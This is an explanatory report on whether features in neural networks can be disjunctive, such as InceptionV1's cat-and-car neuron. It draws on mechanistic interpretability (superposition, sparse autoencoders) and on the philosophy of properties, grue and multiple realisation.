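# Can a Neural Network Feature Be Disjunctive? How to Decide What Counts as One Feature

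## What is a feature, and where can an "or" enter it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Researchers usually explain these computations in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network detects and uses to produce its output, such as a curve in an image or a positive tone in a sentence. They have found many parts of networks that seem to track one such property, and many others that seem to track two or more unrelated ones. They have no agreed rule for deciding whether something is one feature or several.

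*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these had something in common, the researchers used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. The resulting pictures contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and "not some subtle shared feature". This raises the question of whether the neuron detects one property that needs an "or" in its description, or several properties that it mixes together in a single number.

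A neuron whose description needs an "or" may still detect one thing. The network with the cat and car neuron also contains neurons that fire for dog heads facing left and for dog heads facing right, and Olah and colleagues regard these as detectors of one thing, a dog head in any pose. Their glossary calls both sorts of neuron "multifaceted", but it also calls the cat and car neuron "polysemantic" because the things it responds to are unrelated. The distinction depends largely on the word "unrelated", which the glossary does not define.

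### Neurons, directions and dictionaries

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. In InceptionV1 that function is the ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the input. A neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero.

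A layer with 500 neurons produces 500 activations for each input, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space gives each neuron a weight, and the value along that direction is the weighted sum of the activations. For example, if a layer has two neurons with activations 5 and 10, the value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. A single neuron corresponds to the direction that gives that neuron a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0.

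Directions matter because features may line up with them better than with neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each feature has its own direction $W_i$, and that a layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength: $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$ The features can be very complicated functions of the input, and only the step from features to activations is additive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this picture as a useful approximation, since researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures.

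The same picture may also explain polysemantic neurons. In what Elhage and colleagues call superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. The overlap causes some interference, which stays tolerable as long as most features are absent from most inputs. A neuron in such a network contributes to several feature directions, so it responds a little to each of those features, which may be unrelated. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

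Researchers usually look for features in overlapping directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of a layer in the first network as a sum of a few items from a dictionary. The dictionary has many more items than the layer has neurons. Training penalises the autoencoder for inaccurate reconstruction and for using many items at once. Each item is called a latent and has its own activation on any input, usually zero.

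Latents differ from neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the 2024 language model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared a random sample of latents from a dictionary of about a million with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers also inspected 50 latents and 50 neurons by hand and found the neurons much harder to interpret, because a typical neuron fired in several unrelated contexts. This is good evidence that latents are better candidates for single features, but it doesn't show that each latent is one feature, because the training objective rewards only reconstructing activations with few active latents. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a dictionary that reconstructs activations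 well need not correspond to any unique set of concepts. The cat and car puzzle can therefore arise for latents too. Neurons, directions and latents each give one number per input, and "unit" will refer to any of them.

### Three definitions and one test case

So far, this report has used the word "feature" without defining it. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to come up with a satisfactory definition and considered three. Each treats "cat or car" differently, so it is a good test case.

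One option is to call any function of the input a feature. "Cat or car" then qualifies, because it is the function that returns 1 for a picture containing a cat or a car and 0 for every other picture. But "cat or car, unless the number of blue pixels is odd" qualifies too. Elhage and colleagues thought this definition missed what was special about the features they kept observing, which seemed to be basic abstractions for reasoning about the data and to form repeatedly in different models. "Cat" and "car" seemed to them to be features, while "cat+car" and "cat-car" seemed to be mixtures of features. "Cat+car" is a sum and not an "or", so a picture with both a cat and a car scores 2 on the sum but only 1 on the "or". The scores agree for pictures with just one of the two, so the intuition carries over to "or" fairly easily. Elhage and colleagues offer the intuition as something a good definition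 should respect, but they do not derive it from anything.

Features can also be defined as properties people can understand. Whether "cat or car" then counts as a feature depends on what "understand" means. In one sense the property is easy to understand, since a child could sort photographs into those with a cat or a car and those with neither. But if the definition requires a single ordinary concept, "cat or car" fails, because no such concept covers cats and cars and excludes everything else. Elhage and colleagues had a different concern about this definition. AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on some chemical structure that nobody yet understands, and it would be odd to say that this becomes a feature only once someone understands it.

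The paper's working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron. By this definition, "cat or car" is probably not a feature, because a network that has to tell cats from cars, and has neurons to spare, can be expected to give each its own neuron.

The "probably" is needed because the answer depends on the task. A network trained only to sound an alarm at a cat or a car will have an output neuron for "cat or car" however large it grows. The dog-head neurons in InceptionV1 also support this, since some respond to heads facing left, some to heads facing right and some to either. So the third definition rules out only the disjunctions (combinations made with "or", whose alternatives are called disjuncts) that large networks have no use for. Its main advantage over the other two seems to be that it depends on what networks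 do, not on what people find natural. However, it is vague about which networks count and what they are trained on. Elhage and colleagues also concede that the definition is slightly circular, and it is hard to say what "sufficiently large" could mean except "large enough to give every feature a neuron".

More recent definitions have not removed the difficulty. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a network's activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally influences behaviour related to it. They define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information" that one can recognise in different contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. The causal requirement is an improvement because it excludes properties that merely correlate with activations. But the definition still doesn't settle whether "cat or car" is one distinct unit of information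 or two.

### Vehicle and content

These definitions also differ on where a feature is. In *Toy Models of Superposition* it is mostly a property of the input, while in the 2026 survey it is a structure inside the network. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2024) finds the same inconsistency within single papers. He points out that *Zoom In* describes features as "connected by weights", which puts them in the network, but also mentions "dog related features, including heads", which puts them on the dog. Joshi and colleagues list four kinds of object inside the network that are now called features: neurons, directions, dictionary items and the nodes of circuits (the subnetworks that researchers use to explain particular behaviours).

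Williams addresses this problem with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. A representation has a vehicle, the internal thing that does the representing, and a content, what the vehicle represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In an image classifier, the vehicle might be a neuron's activation or a direction, and the content might be a dog's head or a curve. It is clearest to use "feature" for the content, meaning a property of the input that the network represents and uses, and "vehicle" for whatever carries it.

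*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to separate research into what a model represents from research into which parts of the model do the representing. An "or" can appear either in what is represented or in the parts that represent it.

On the content side, one vehicle may have disjunctive content, meaning that it stands for "A or B". The cat and car neuron is the obvious candidate, but it might instead have two separate meanings, like the word "bank". "Bank" can refer to a financial institution or to the side of a river, depending on the surrounding sentence, and nobody concludes that it has the single meaning "financial institution or riverside". Similarly, the neuron's activation might mean "cat" on some occasions and "car" on others, depending on the activity of other neurons. In that case, no part of the network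 would represent "cat or car". Deciding between these readings requires looking at what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

On the vehicle side, one content may be carried by vehicle 1 or by vehicle 2. This is disjunctive realisation. For example, one of InceptionV1's middle layers has a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom of its input window and car windows at the top. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. The content, car, appears to be the same in both layers, but its vehicle changes from one neuron to a pattern over many, which raises the question of whether this is one feature or two.

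The spread-out car feature also shows why people confuse the two questions. One of the dog neurons in the later layer seems to respond to dogs or cars, which is a puzzle about content. Whether the car feature sits in one neuron or in a pattern over many is a puzzle about realisation. Both puzzles concern the same weights, but solving one does not solve the other. For example, someone could hold that the car feature is a single feature realised in two ways and also deny that any neuron represents "dog or car".

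Mistakes about realisation can have practical consequences. Researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing certain requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that it may be only one of several internal structures with that effect. Anyone who removed the direction and assumed that the model could no longer refuse might be wrong.

### Why the wording settles nothing

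We can't tell whether a feature is single by checking whether its description contains an "or", because a description can gain or lose an "or" while the thing it describes stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on properties separates predicates, which are pieces of language, from the properties they express, and the word "or" belongs to predicates.

Everything red is some particular shade of red, and everything that has one of those shades is red. So "red" applies to the same things as "scarlet or crimson or ...", with every shade listed. Philosophers call red a determinable and its shades determinates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*, the most common way to reduce determinables to something simpler is to identify them with disjunctions of their most specific determinates. Whether or not we accept that reduction,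 an ordinary red detector in a neural network can be accurately described by a long list of shades joined by "or".

Inventing a word can also remove an "or". If "catomobile" means anything that is a cat or a car, then one word accurately describes the InceptionV1 unit, leaving aside the legs. The new word doesn't change the network, cats or cars. Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word of this sort, "grue", in a famous puzzle about prediction.

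This matters because researchers rely on verbal descriptions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, write explanations of latents and then use them to predict how strongly those latents would fire on new examples. This procedure tests whether a description is accurate, but it cannot distinguish "cat or car" from "catomobile", because anyone who knows the definition of "catomobile" will make the same predictions from both. Preferring short descriptions does not help much either, because length depends on the words available. A describer without the word "cutlery" would have to write "knife, fork or spoon" and might well suspect a polysemantic unit.

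Red does seem to differ from an arbitrary combination like "red or round", even if grammar cannot express the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, determinates of the same determinable resemble one another, as red and blue do in both being colours. They also exclude one another, since nothing can be red all over and blue all over. Disjuncts need not do either. In John Searle's example, yellow is more specific than "yellow or angry", but being yellow is not a way of being yellow-or-angry in the sense that it is a way of being coloured.

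The second mark is weak when applied to networks. A dog's head cannot face left and right at once, but a cat's face and a car's front cannot fill the same patch of a photograph either, so the dog-head unit and the cat-and-car unit both pass. Only resemblance is left to distinguish them. Two dog heads are alike, while a cat's face and a car's front are not much alike, at least to a human observer. Feature visualisation can only partly show whether they are alike in any respect that matters to the network, because it shows what activates a unit but not what later layers do with its output.

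The encyclopedia also reports Gideon Rosen's argument that someone with no idea of cerulean can still be competent with the word "blue" and know a great deal about the colour, which is odd if blue is just a disjunction with cerulean among its disjuncts. A network might likewise detect red without distinguishing scarlet from crimson. "Scarlet or crimson" would then be true of the inputs that make the unit fire but misleading about how the network picks them out. The dog heads complicate this, because InceptionV1 does distinguish left-facing from right-facing heads before it combines them, and the combined unit still looks like a detector of one thing.

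So the test has to depend on more than wording. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use for calling a unit monosemantic (having a single meaning). The unit may fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect a particular concept, have a short description in ordinary language, play one causal role in the computation, or be impossible to split into smaller components. The short-description criterion fails because coining a word can make a long description short. The concept criterion may fail too, if coining a word is enough to make a concept. The other three concern inputs or the network's workings, which a new word doesn't change, but a unit can meet one of them and fail another.

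## Why do some philosophers deny that disjunctions are properties?

Philosophers have long argued about whether a phrase like "red or round" names a property, and most agree that the wording can't settle the matter. David Armstrong made the best-known case against disjunctive properties in *A Theory of Universals* (1978) and restated it in an introductory book, *Universals* (1989). Armstrong believed in universals, properties that are literally the same thing in every object that has them. If two stones have the same mass, for example, there is one mass that both have. He denied that "P or Q" is a universal, even when P and Q both are.

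### Armstrong's arguments

Suppose one object has electric charge C but lacks mass M, and another has mass M but lacks charge C. The description "has charge C or mass M" is true of both. If it named a universal, the two objects would have to share something identical. But we know only that one has a certain charge and the other a certain mass, which gives us no reason to think they have anything in common. Armstrong concludes that "charge C or mass M" is a perfectly good description but corresponds to no universal.

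A defender of disjunctive properties can reply that the objects do have being C-or-M in common. In 1978 Armstrong called this sort of conclusion "laughable". Meinertsen (2020), in *Against Disjunctive Properties*, also rejects disjunctive properties but concedes that Armstrong's remarks contain no serious argument against the reply. Armstrong needs some independent reason to exclude being C-or-M.

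His argument from causation is meant to provide one. Charge C makes an object repel objects with the same kind of charge. Once we have listed everything the object can do because it has C, saying that it also has "C or M" adds nothing to the list. Armstrong held that everything real makes a difference to what things can do, so a property that adds no causal powers is surplus.

Neither argument counts against conjunctive properties. All objects with charge C and mass M share both, and the combination may have effects beyond those the charge and the mass would have separately. Armstrong therefore accepted conjunctive universals. He rejected negative ones, such as "not having charge C", for much the same reasons he rejected disjunctive ones.

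Armstrong was also suspicious of how easily we can invent disjunctive properties. If we know that something is P, we can infer by logic alone that it is P or Q, whatever Q is. Armstrong thought that we have to discover which universals exist through scientific investigation, so he took this ease as a reason to doubt disjunctive properties. Meinertsen finds this argument weaker than the other two, because disjunctive properties are easy to construct by definition, and their defenders won't see that as an objection.

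Alan Penczek (1997) offers a counterexample to the causal argument, which Meinertsen discusses. A trainer teaches a pigeon called Sophie to peck at red objects and, separately, to peck at triangular ones. Sophie then sees a red triangle and pecks. She would still have pecked if the object had been only red or only triangular, but not if it had been neither. Penczek concludes that she pecked because the object was red-or-triangular, so at least one disjunctive property plays a causal role.

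Meinertsen replies that Penczek has confused causes with explanations. Mentioning "red or triangular" may better explain why Sophie pecked, since it tells us about her training, but the causes are only redness and triangularity. This reply works if we want to know what exists at the most basic level, but it is less helpful for interpretability, where the goal is usually a good explanation. Even if we side with Penczek, the example doesn't show that Sophie detects a single property. She may have two separate habits that both lead her to peck, and a neuron could similarly be activated by two unrelated sources of input.

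Armstrong's standard also excludes much more than disjunctions. He thought that the best candidates for universals were the properties of physics, such as mass and charge, and that everyday types such as "red" and "horse" were rough classifications covering whole families of universals. To show how such a family could hang together, he adapted Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that games have no single thing in common, only overlapping similarities. Suppose that five games have these properties:

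| Game | Properties |
|---|---|
| a | F, G, H, J |
| b | G, H, J, K |
| c | H, J, K, L |
| d | J, K, L, M |
| e | K, L, M, N |

Each game shares three properties with the next, but the first and last share none. "Dog head" is probably a family of this kind. If so, neither "dog head" nor "dog head or car front" names a universal, and Armstrong's standard is too strict for deciding which of them could be one feature.

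### Naturalness by degrees

The American philosopher David Lewis used "property" more permissively. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he counted any class of actual or possible things as a property. The property of being a donkey is the class of all actual and possible donkeys. "Golden or wooden" is a property too, since there is a class of things that are golden or wooden. On this view disjunctive properties exist, but so does a property for every other collection, however miscellaneous.

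There are too many properties of this kind to explain why some things are alike. As Lewis put it, properties "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". In a world of just ten things, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 classes. Any two of the things belong together to 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 of those classes, whether they are perfect duplicates or a dog and a car. We therefore can't learn how alike two things are by counting the properties they share.

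Lewis's solution was to pick out a small minority of natural properties, which account for resemblances between things and for their causal powers. Naturalness comes in degrees. A property is perfectly natural if the things that have it are exactly those that share a particular universal. Lewis's example of a less natural property is being metallic. There may be no universal that all metallic things share, but each has one or another of a "close-knit family" of universals, which makes being metallic fairly natural.

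"Has one or another of a family of universals" is a disjunction, so this example shows that Lewis leaves room for disjunctions that are nearly as good as single properties, provided their disjuncts belong together. We can then ask how natural "A or B" is instead of whether it is a property. "Dog head facing left or dog head facing right" is plausibly quite natural, while "dog head or car front" is not.

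Lewis did not insist that universals exist. He thought one could also take naturalness as a basic fact that needs no analysis, or define it through resemblance. Any two things are alike in some way, so the resemblance definition requires the members of a natural class to resemble one another in a way that they don't resemble anything outside it. Dog heads seem to meet this requirement, at least roughly. For "dog head or car front" to meet it, every dog head would have to resemble every car front in some respect that cat faces and car doors lack.

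Some philosophers would give disjunctions a higher status than Lewis did. Carmichael, in *Immanence in Abundance*, defends a theory on which even the abundant properties are universals present in the things that have them. Even if everything golden or wooden contains the universal *being golden or wooden*, we still need something like naturalness to explain why a gold ring and a wooden spoon are not much alike.

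### Grue, bleen and a change of basis

It is tempting to say that "green" is natural because it is simple, and that an invented word is unnatural because its definition contains an "or". Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", which he published in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), shows why this doesn't work. Choose some future time t, and define two words:

- Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t.
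- Something is bleen if it is blue and someone observes it before t, or if it is green and nobody observes it before t.

Every emerald observed so far is green. Each is also grue, because it is green and was observed before t. So our evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second generalisation implies that emeralds first observed after t are blue. Nobody believes this, and the puzzle is why our evidence supports one generalisation and not the other. Philosophers call a property projectible if finding something true of some of its instances supports expecting it of the others. They also use the word for properties, like green, that we can safely extend from observed cases to new ones.

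As *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains, someone who began with "grue" and "bleen" could object to "green" for the same reason others object to "grue", which is that its definition is disjunctive and mentions a time. That person would define a green thing as one that is grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t. This definition is correct, because "green" coincides with "grue" for things observed before t and with "bleen" for everything else. So whether "green" is disjunctive depends on which terms a speaker starts with, and the form of the definitions doesn't show which terms are the right ones to start with.

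Lewis answers that grue things do not all resemble one another, whichever words we start from. An emerald observed today and a sapphire that nobody ever sees are both grue, but one is green and the other is blue. Goodman himself appealed to what he called entrenchment. People have made many predictions using "green" and hardly any using "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that this solution has received surprisingly little attention. Goodman's solution would be hard to apply to a neural network, because the network may use a property that no human has ever named.

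Changing the coordinates in which we describe a network's activations has a similar effect. Suppose that a layer has two neurons. Neuron a has activation 10 when the image contains a dog head and 0 otherwise, and neuron b does the same for car fronts. We can describe the layer equally well with two new coordinates:

p = 0.6a + 0.8b  
q = 0.8a − 0.6b

This is a change of basis, meaning a change in the set of directions along which we measure activations. Here are the values for the four possible kinds of image:

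| Image contains | a | b | p | q |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dog head only | 10 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Car front only | 0 | 10 | 8 | −6 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who starts from a and b will describe p as a mixture that responds to dog heads or car fronts. But someone who starts from p and q can recover the original neurons:

a = 0.6p + 0.8q  
b = 0.8p − 0.6q

These formulas have the same form as the first pair. If we start with p and q as the simple coordinates, the dog-head neuron is the mixture, just as "green" is disjunctive for someone who starts from "grue" and "bleen".

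However, the comparison is limited because the coordinate p, like "cat+car", is a sum rather than an "or", so its value rises to 14 when both objects are present.

The two descriptions of the layer also lead to the same predictions, because we can calculate a and b from p and q for every image, including untested ones. "Green" and "grue" lead to different predictions. A closer counterpart to "grue" would be the hypothesis that a neuron responds to dog heads in every image tested so far and to car fronts in all other images. This hypothesis fits every test result to date, and a change of basis does not rule it out.

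Finally, the network's design can give us a reason to prefer a and b to p and q. If p and q were the neurons, and the network applied a ReLU to each of them, it would change the car front's q value from −6 to 0. Converting back would then give a = 4.8 and b = 6.4, so the car front would look like a mixture of a dog head and a car front. If a and b are the neurons, the ReLU leaves every value in the table unchanged. Elhage and colleagues call a basis that the network's design singles out a privileged basis. When the next layer receives the activations only through weights, we don't have this reason to prefer a and b, because we can rewrite those weights for p and q and get identical outputs.

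So some facts about coordinates are facts about the network and not just about our notation. But a coordinate can be special to the network without corresponding to a natural property. For example, the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars is part of a privileged basis, but this doesn't make cats resemble cars.

### Which disjunctions might be real properties?

If we can't tell from a description's form whether a property is disjunctive, perhaps we can tell from the things the description applies to. In *Disjunctive Predicates* (1970), David Sanford tried to define disjunctiveness by resemblance. The details of any such definition are tricky, but a simple version starts by dividing the things a description covers into two groups. The description is disjunctive if something outside it is more like every member of one group than any member of the other group is.

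"Dog head or car front" counts as disjunctive under this test, because a wolf's head is more like every dog head than any car front is. "Grue" also counts as disjunctive, because a green emerald that nobody observes before t is not grue, but its colour is closer to that of the observed green things than the colour of any blue thing is. "Green" does not, because if we split the greens into yellowish and bluish ones, the shades on either side of the dividing line are closer to each other than either is to any colour outside green. These results hold whether we speak of "green" or "grue", as long as resemblance depends on the things themselves and not on our words.

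The description "dog head facing left or dog head facing right" is a harder case. In outline, a left-facing dog resembles a left-facing wolf more than it resembles a right-facing dog. So the description is disjunctive if we compare outlines, but not if we compare kinds of animal. For a network, we could compare images by the distance between the activations they produce, but that distance can differ from layer to layer. An early layer might place the left-facing wolf and dog closer together, while a later one might do so for the two dogs. A test of resemblance therefore needs to specify how to compare things, because that choice can change whether a description counts as disjunctive.

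Lenny Clapp's *Disjunctive Properties: Multiple Realizations* (2001) argues instead that a disjunctive property is real when its disjuncts share causal powers. The idea is close to the subset view of realisation. According to *The Subset View of Realization*, one property realises another when the second's causal powers are a subset of the first's. For example, suppose being in pain consists in having powers E and F. If one brain state has powers E, F and G, and another has E, F and H, both realise pain. "Being in the first state or the second" then corresponds to something real, namely having E and F.

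This gives Clapp an answer to Armstrong. Being in pain can be real even though it adds no powers to being in the first brain state, because it consists of powers that the two states share. The same defence applies to "charge C or mass M" only if the charge and the mass have some relevant power in common.

Dog heads and car fronts share many powers, such as reflecting light and casting shadows, but tables have those powers too. Dog heads and car fronts also both make a certain unit fire, which tables may not do. But if that shared power were enough, every unit would detect a single real property, because whatever makes a unit fire has the power to make it fire. For the test to be informative, we have to look at what happens after the unit fires.

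A unit with an activation of 5 automatically contributes the same amounts to the next layer, whether a dog head or a car front caused the activation. But those contributions can combine differently with the rest of the network's activity. If the network then treats the two cases the same way, "dog head or car front" begins to look like a property it uses. If other units separate the cases and send them to different outputs, the shared activation is poor evidence of a shared property.

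Louise Antony defends disjunctive properties by appealing to what their instances have in common. Her example in *Who's afraid of disjunctive properties?* (2003) is "cow or bull". As Meinertsen reports the argument, English speakers need a disjunction here, while German speakers can use the single noun *Kuh* for either animal. This difference between the languages does not affect the animals. Cows and bulls belong to the same species, so they have something real in common, and Armstrong was wrong to assume that the instances of a disjunction share nothing.

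Meinertsen objects that this doesn't address Armstrong's argument, which concerned distinct properties. Being a cow and being a bull are not distinct in the required sense, because both include being a domesticated bovine. A reviewer of Meinertsen's paper replied that the same problem then arises for "male or female". Meinertsen answered that those properties also share a component, being an organism, and that the same reply would work for any further disjunction.

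That answer applies too widely. If sharing any component prevents two properties from being distinct, then being a dog head and being a car front aren't distinct, since both include being a physical object. Armstrong's argument would then exclude hardly any disjunctions. A better requirement is that the common property should cover the disjuncts and not much else. "Domesticated bovine" does this fairly well for cows and bulls, but "physical object" covers far more than dog heads and car fronts. A narrower property might work, perhaps a symmetrical arrangement with two round shapes near the top. We could test this by showing a unit images of other things with the same arrangement.

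### Resemblance, causal powers and projectibility

These arguments supply tests of resemblance and shared causal powers, and Goodman's puzzle supplies a test of projectibility. Lack of projectibility has become a standard objection to disjunctive properties in the philosophy of science. As *Multiple Realizability and Disjunction for the Special Sciences* (Molina Marchese, 2024) describes the worry, scientific generalisations need natural kinds, which are groupings that support explanation and prediction, and a disjunction of varied properties doesn't usually form one. Jaegwon Kim's argument about jade, a name for two different minerals, rests on the same worry.

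Molina Marchese explores a way for some disjunctions to count as properties. A natural kind might be a homeostatic property cluster, which is a group of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. No single property has to be present in every member of the kind. Dog heads fit this account well, since common ancestry and development explain why muzzles, ears and fur tend to occur together even though breeds vary. If we find a certain bone in twenty dog heads, we have good reason to expect it in the next one, but no reason to expect it in a car front. No mechanism ties the properties of dog heads to those of car fronts.

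To apply this test to a unit in a network, we could study how the network uses the unit's activation when the image contains a dog head, then predict what the network will do when the image contains a car front. If such predictions keep succeeding, the grouping is projectible for explaining that network, even if it would be useless to a zoologist or a mechanic. Because projectibility depends on the purpose, we have to say which generalisations we want to extend.

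The three tests can also disagree. Fool's gold looks like gold, but it reacts differently with acids, and what we learn about the chemistry of one doesn't carry over to the other. Coins and banknotes look different, yet both can pay for bread, and an economist can make predictions about cash that hold for both. A dog-head detector may be more like the case of coins and banknotes. Two dog heads in different poses can have very little in common pixel by pixel but have the same effects on everything the network does next.

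## Does multiple realisation turn a property into a disjunction?

Coins and banknotes are an example of multiple realisation, in which things of different lower-level kinds bring about, or realise, the same higher-level property. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives memory as another example. Humans remember things using the hippocampus, and bees using a very different structure called the mushroom bodies. A description of the physical basis of memory in both animals therefore needs an "or". Philosophers disagree about whether this makes memory itself a disjunctive property, like "red or round". The same dispute arises for any feature with more than one vehicle, such as the car feature that InceptionV1 carries first in one neuron and then in a pattern over many.

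### Putnam's octopus and Fodor's money

Hilary Putnam brought multiple realisation into the philosophy of mind in "Psychological Predicates" (1967). He argued against the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, in the way that water is H₂O. If pain were a brain state, there would have to be one physical and chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in whenever they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam thought it very unlikely that such a state exists.

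A defender of the theory could reply that to be in pain is to be in the human brain state or the reptile one or the octopus one. Putnam wrote that this reply "does not have to be taken seriously" but didn't explain why.

Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) argues that a kind of event in a special science, meaning any science other than basic physics, may be disjunctive when described physically. Fodor's main example is Gresham's law in economics, which states that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people will keep the silver one and spend the other. The law is about payments, and people can pay with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills or by signing a cheque. A physical description of all these events would be "wildly disjunctive". It would also have to cover payment systems that nobody has invented yet, because a law applies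 to possible cases as well as actual ones.

Fodor held that every individual payment is a physical event that obeys the laws of physics. But he thought it would be an astonishing accident if the kind "payment" matched any kind that physicists use.

This leaves the possibility that Gresham's law corresponds to a physical law with an "or" in it. Suppose economists discover a law that S leads to T. Physical states P1 and P2 each realise S, and Q1 and Q2 each realise T. Suppose also that P1 causes Q1 by one physical law and P2 causes Q2 by another. It follows that whenever P1 or P2 occurs, Q1 or Q2 occurs too. This looks like a physical version of the economists' law.

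Fodor agreed that the combined statement is true, but he denied that it is a law, because joining two laws with "or" needn't produce another law. He compared it with two unrelated laws: sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and friction causes heat. It follows that whenever there is either sunlight on green plants or friction, there is either carbohydrate production or heat. Fodor did not regard this as a third law.

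His account also explains how economics can have laws with exceptions even if physics has none. Suppose a third state, P3, sometimes realises S, and no physical law connects P3 to Q1 or Q2. When P3 occurs, S may occur without T, which is an exception to the economists' law but doesn't break any law of physics.

Fodor's argument is weakest in its notion of a natural kind. He suggested that the natural kinds of a science are the ones that appear in its laws, but he also held that a law must be about natural kinds. He admitted that this is circular and that he did not know how to avoid the circularity. The example of sunlight and friction doesn't help much either, because the two processes have no obvious connection, whereas shell beads and cheques at least serve the same purpose. Fodor needed an independent reason to think that a disjunction of realisers cannot appear in a law. Jaegwon Kim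 found one, and then argued that it counted as much against Fodor's view as against the view Fodor was attacking.

### Kim's argument from jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, begins with jade, which is two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite, though people once thought it was one. Suppose we have examined millions of pieces of jade and all were green. "Jade is green" then seems very well supported. But if we check the records and discover that every piece was jadeite, we have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite. We can then no longer be confident that the next piece of jade will be green, so jade is not, in Goodman's term, projectible.

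Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates the point with a medical example. Suppose that ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis, with no contrary cases. Each of these people also has "arthritis or lupus". If this disjunction were projectible, the 50,000 cases would be good evidence that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, and therefore everyone with lupus. But the records contain no information about lupus, and the obvious explanation is that the disjunction is not projectible.

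Kim objects to disjunctions of things that differ in important ways. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but this disjunction is harmless. The two groups are alike in the ways that matter, so we can still learn about emeralds in general from African ones. Jadeite and nephrite differ in molecular structure, and many of a mineral's properties depend on that structure.

Kim then applies the same reasoning to pain. Suppose that humans are in pain when they are in brain state H, reptiles when they are in state R, and Martians when they are in state M, and that there are no other realisers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

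1. As a matter of natural law, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in H, R or M.
2. H, R and M are unlike one another in their causal powers.
3. A disjunction of unlike states is not projectible.
4. If two properties always go together as a matter of natural law, either both are projectible or neither is.
5. So pain is not projectible.
6. A scientific kind has to be projectible.
7. So pain is not a scientific kind.

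Suppose we establish that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. According to Kim, this happens because of the way human brains are wired. Martian brains are wired differently, so the human evidence gives us no reason to expect that such pains would make Martians anxious.

Kim supports the argument with the principle that an individual pain has exactly the same causal powers as the physical state that realises it. Any other powers would have no physical source, and Kim thinks no serious physicalist could accept that. Pains with dissimilar realisers therefore have dissimilar causal powers.

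Premise 4 is false if "projectible" describes what people are justified in believing, because a doctor could have good reason to expect pain without having heard of H, R or M. Block suggests that Kim needs an objective notion of evidence, on which the facts support both predictions equally whether or not anyone knows that the properties go together.

The argument creates a dilemma for Fodor. If pain is not projectible, there can be no general science of pain. If it is projectible, premises 3 and 4 imply that H, R and M must be alike. But philosophers had argued that psychology can't be reduced to neuroscience because the realisers of mental states are so different. Kim concludes that these philosophers can't rely on these differences and also expect a unified psychology.

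Kim still accepts that people feel pain. He thinks there can be a science of human pain and a science of reptile pain, each explaining it through the relevant brain states. He calls this local reduction. Its main difficulty is knowing where to stop dividing pain into kinds, since people's brains differ and a single brain changes with age and injury. Block points out that if human pain also turned out to have several realisers, Kim might have to limit each science to one person's pain, or even to one person's pain at one time. Kim replies that neuroscientists have found enough similarity within species to make their research worthwhile. He accepts that if people differed greatly in the relevant ways, a general human psychology would be impossible.

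### Is pain the same property as a list of its realisers?

In a 1997 sequel with the same main title, *Special sciences*, Fodor denied Kim's claim that a property with disjunctive realisation is itself disjunctive. Kim had argued from the way many philosophers define pain, as the property of being in some state that injuries typically cause and that typically leads to certain behaviour. If H, R and M are the only states with that role, then being in a state with the role is just being in H, R or M. Kim therefore considered the property disjunctive, even though its definition doesn't list the states with an "or".

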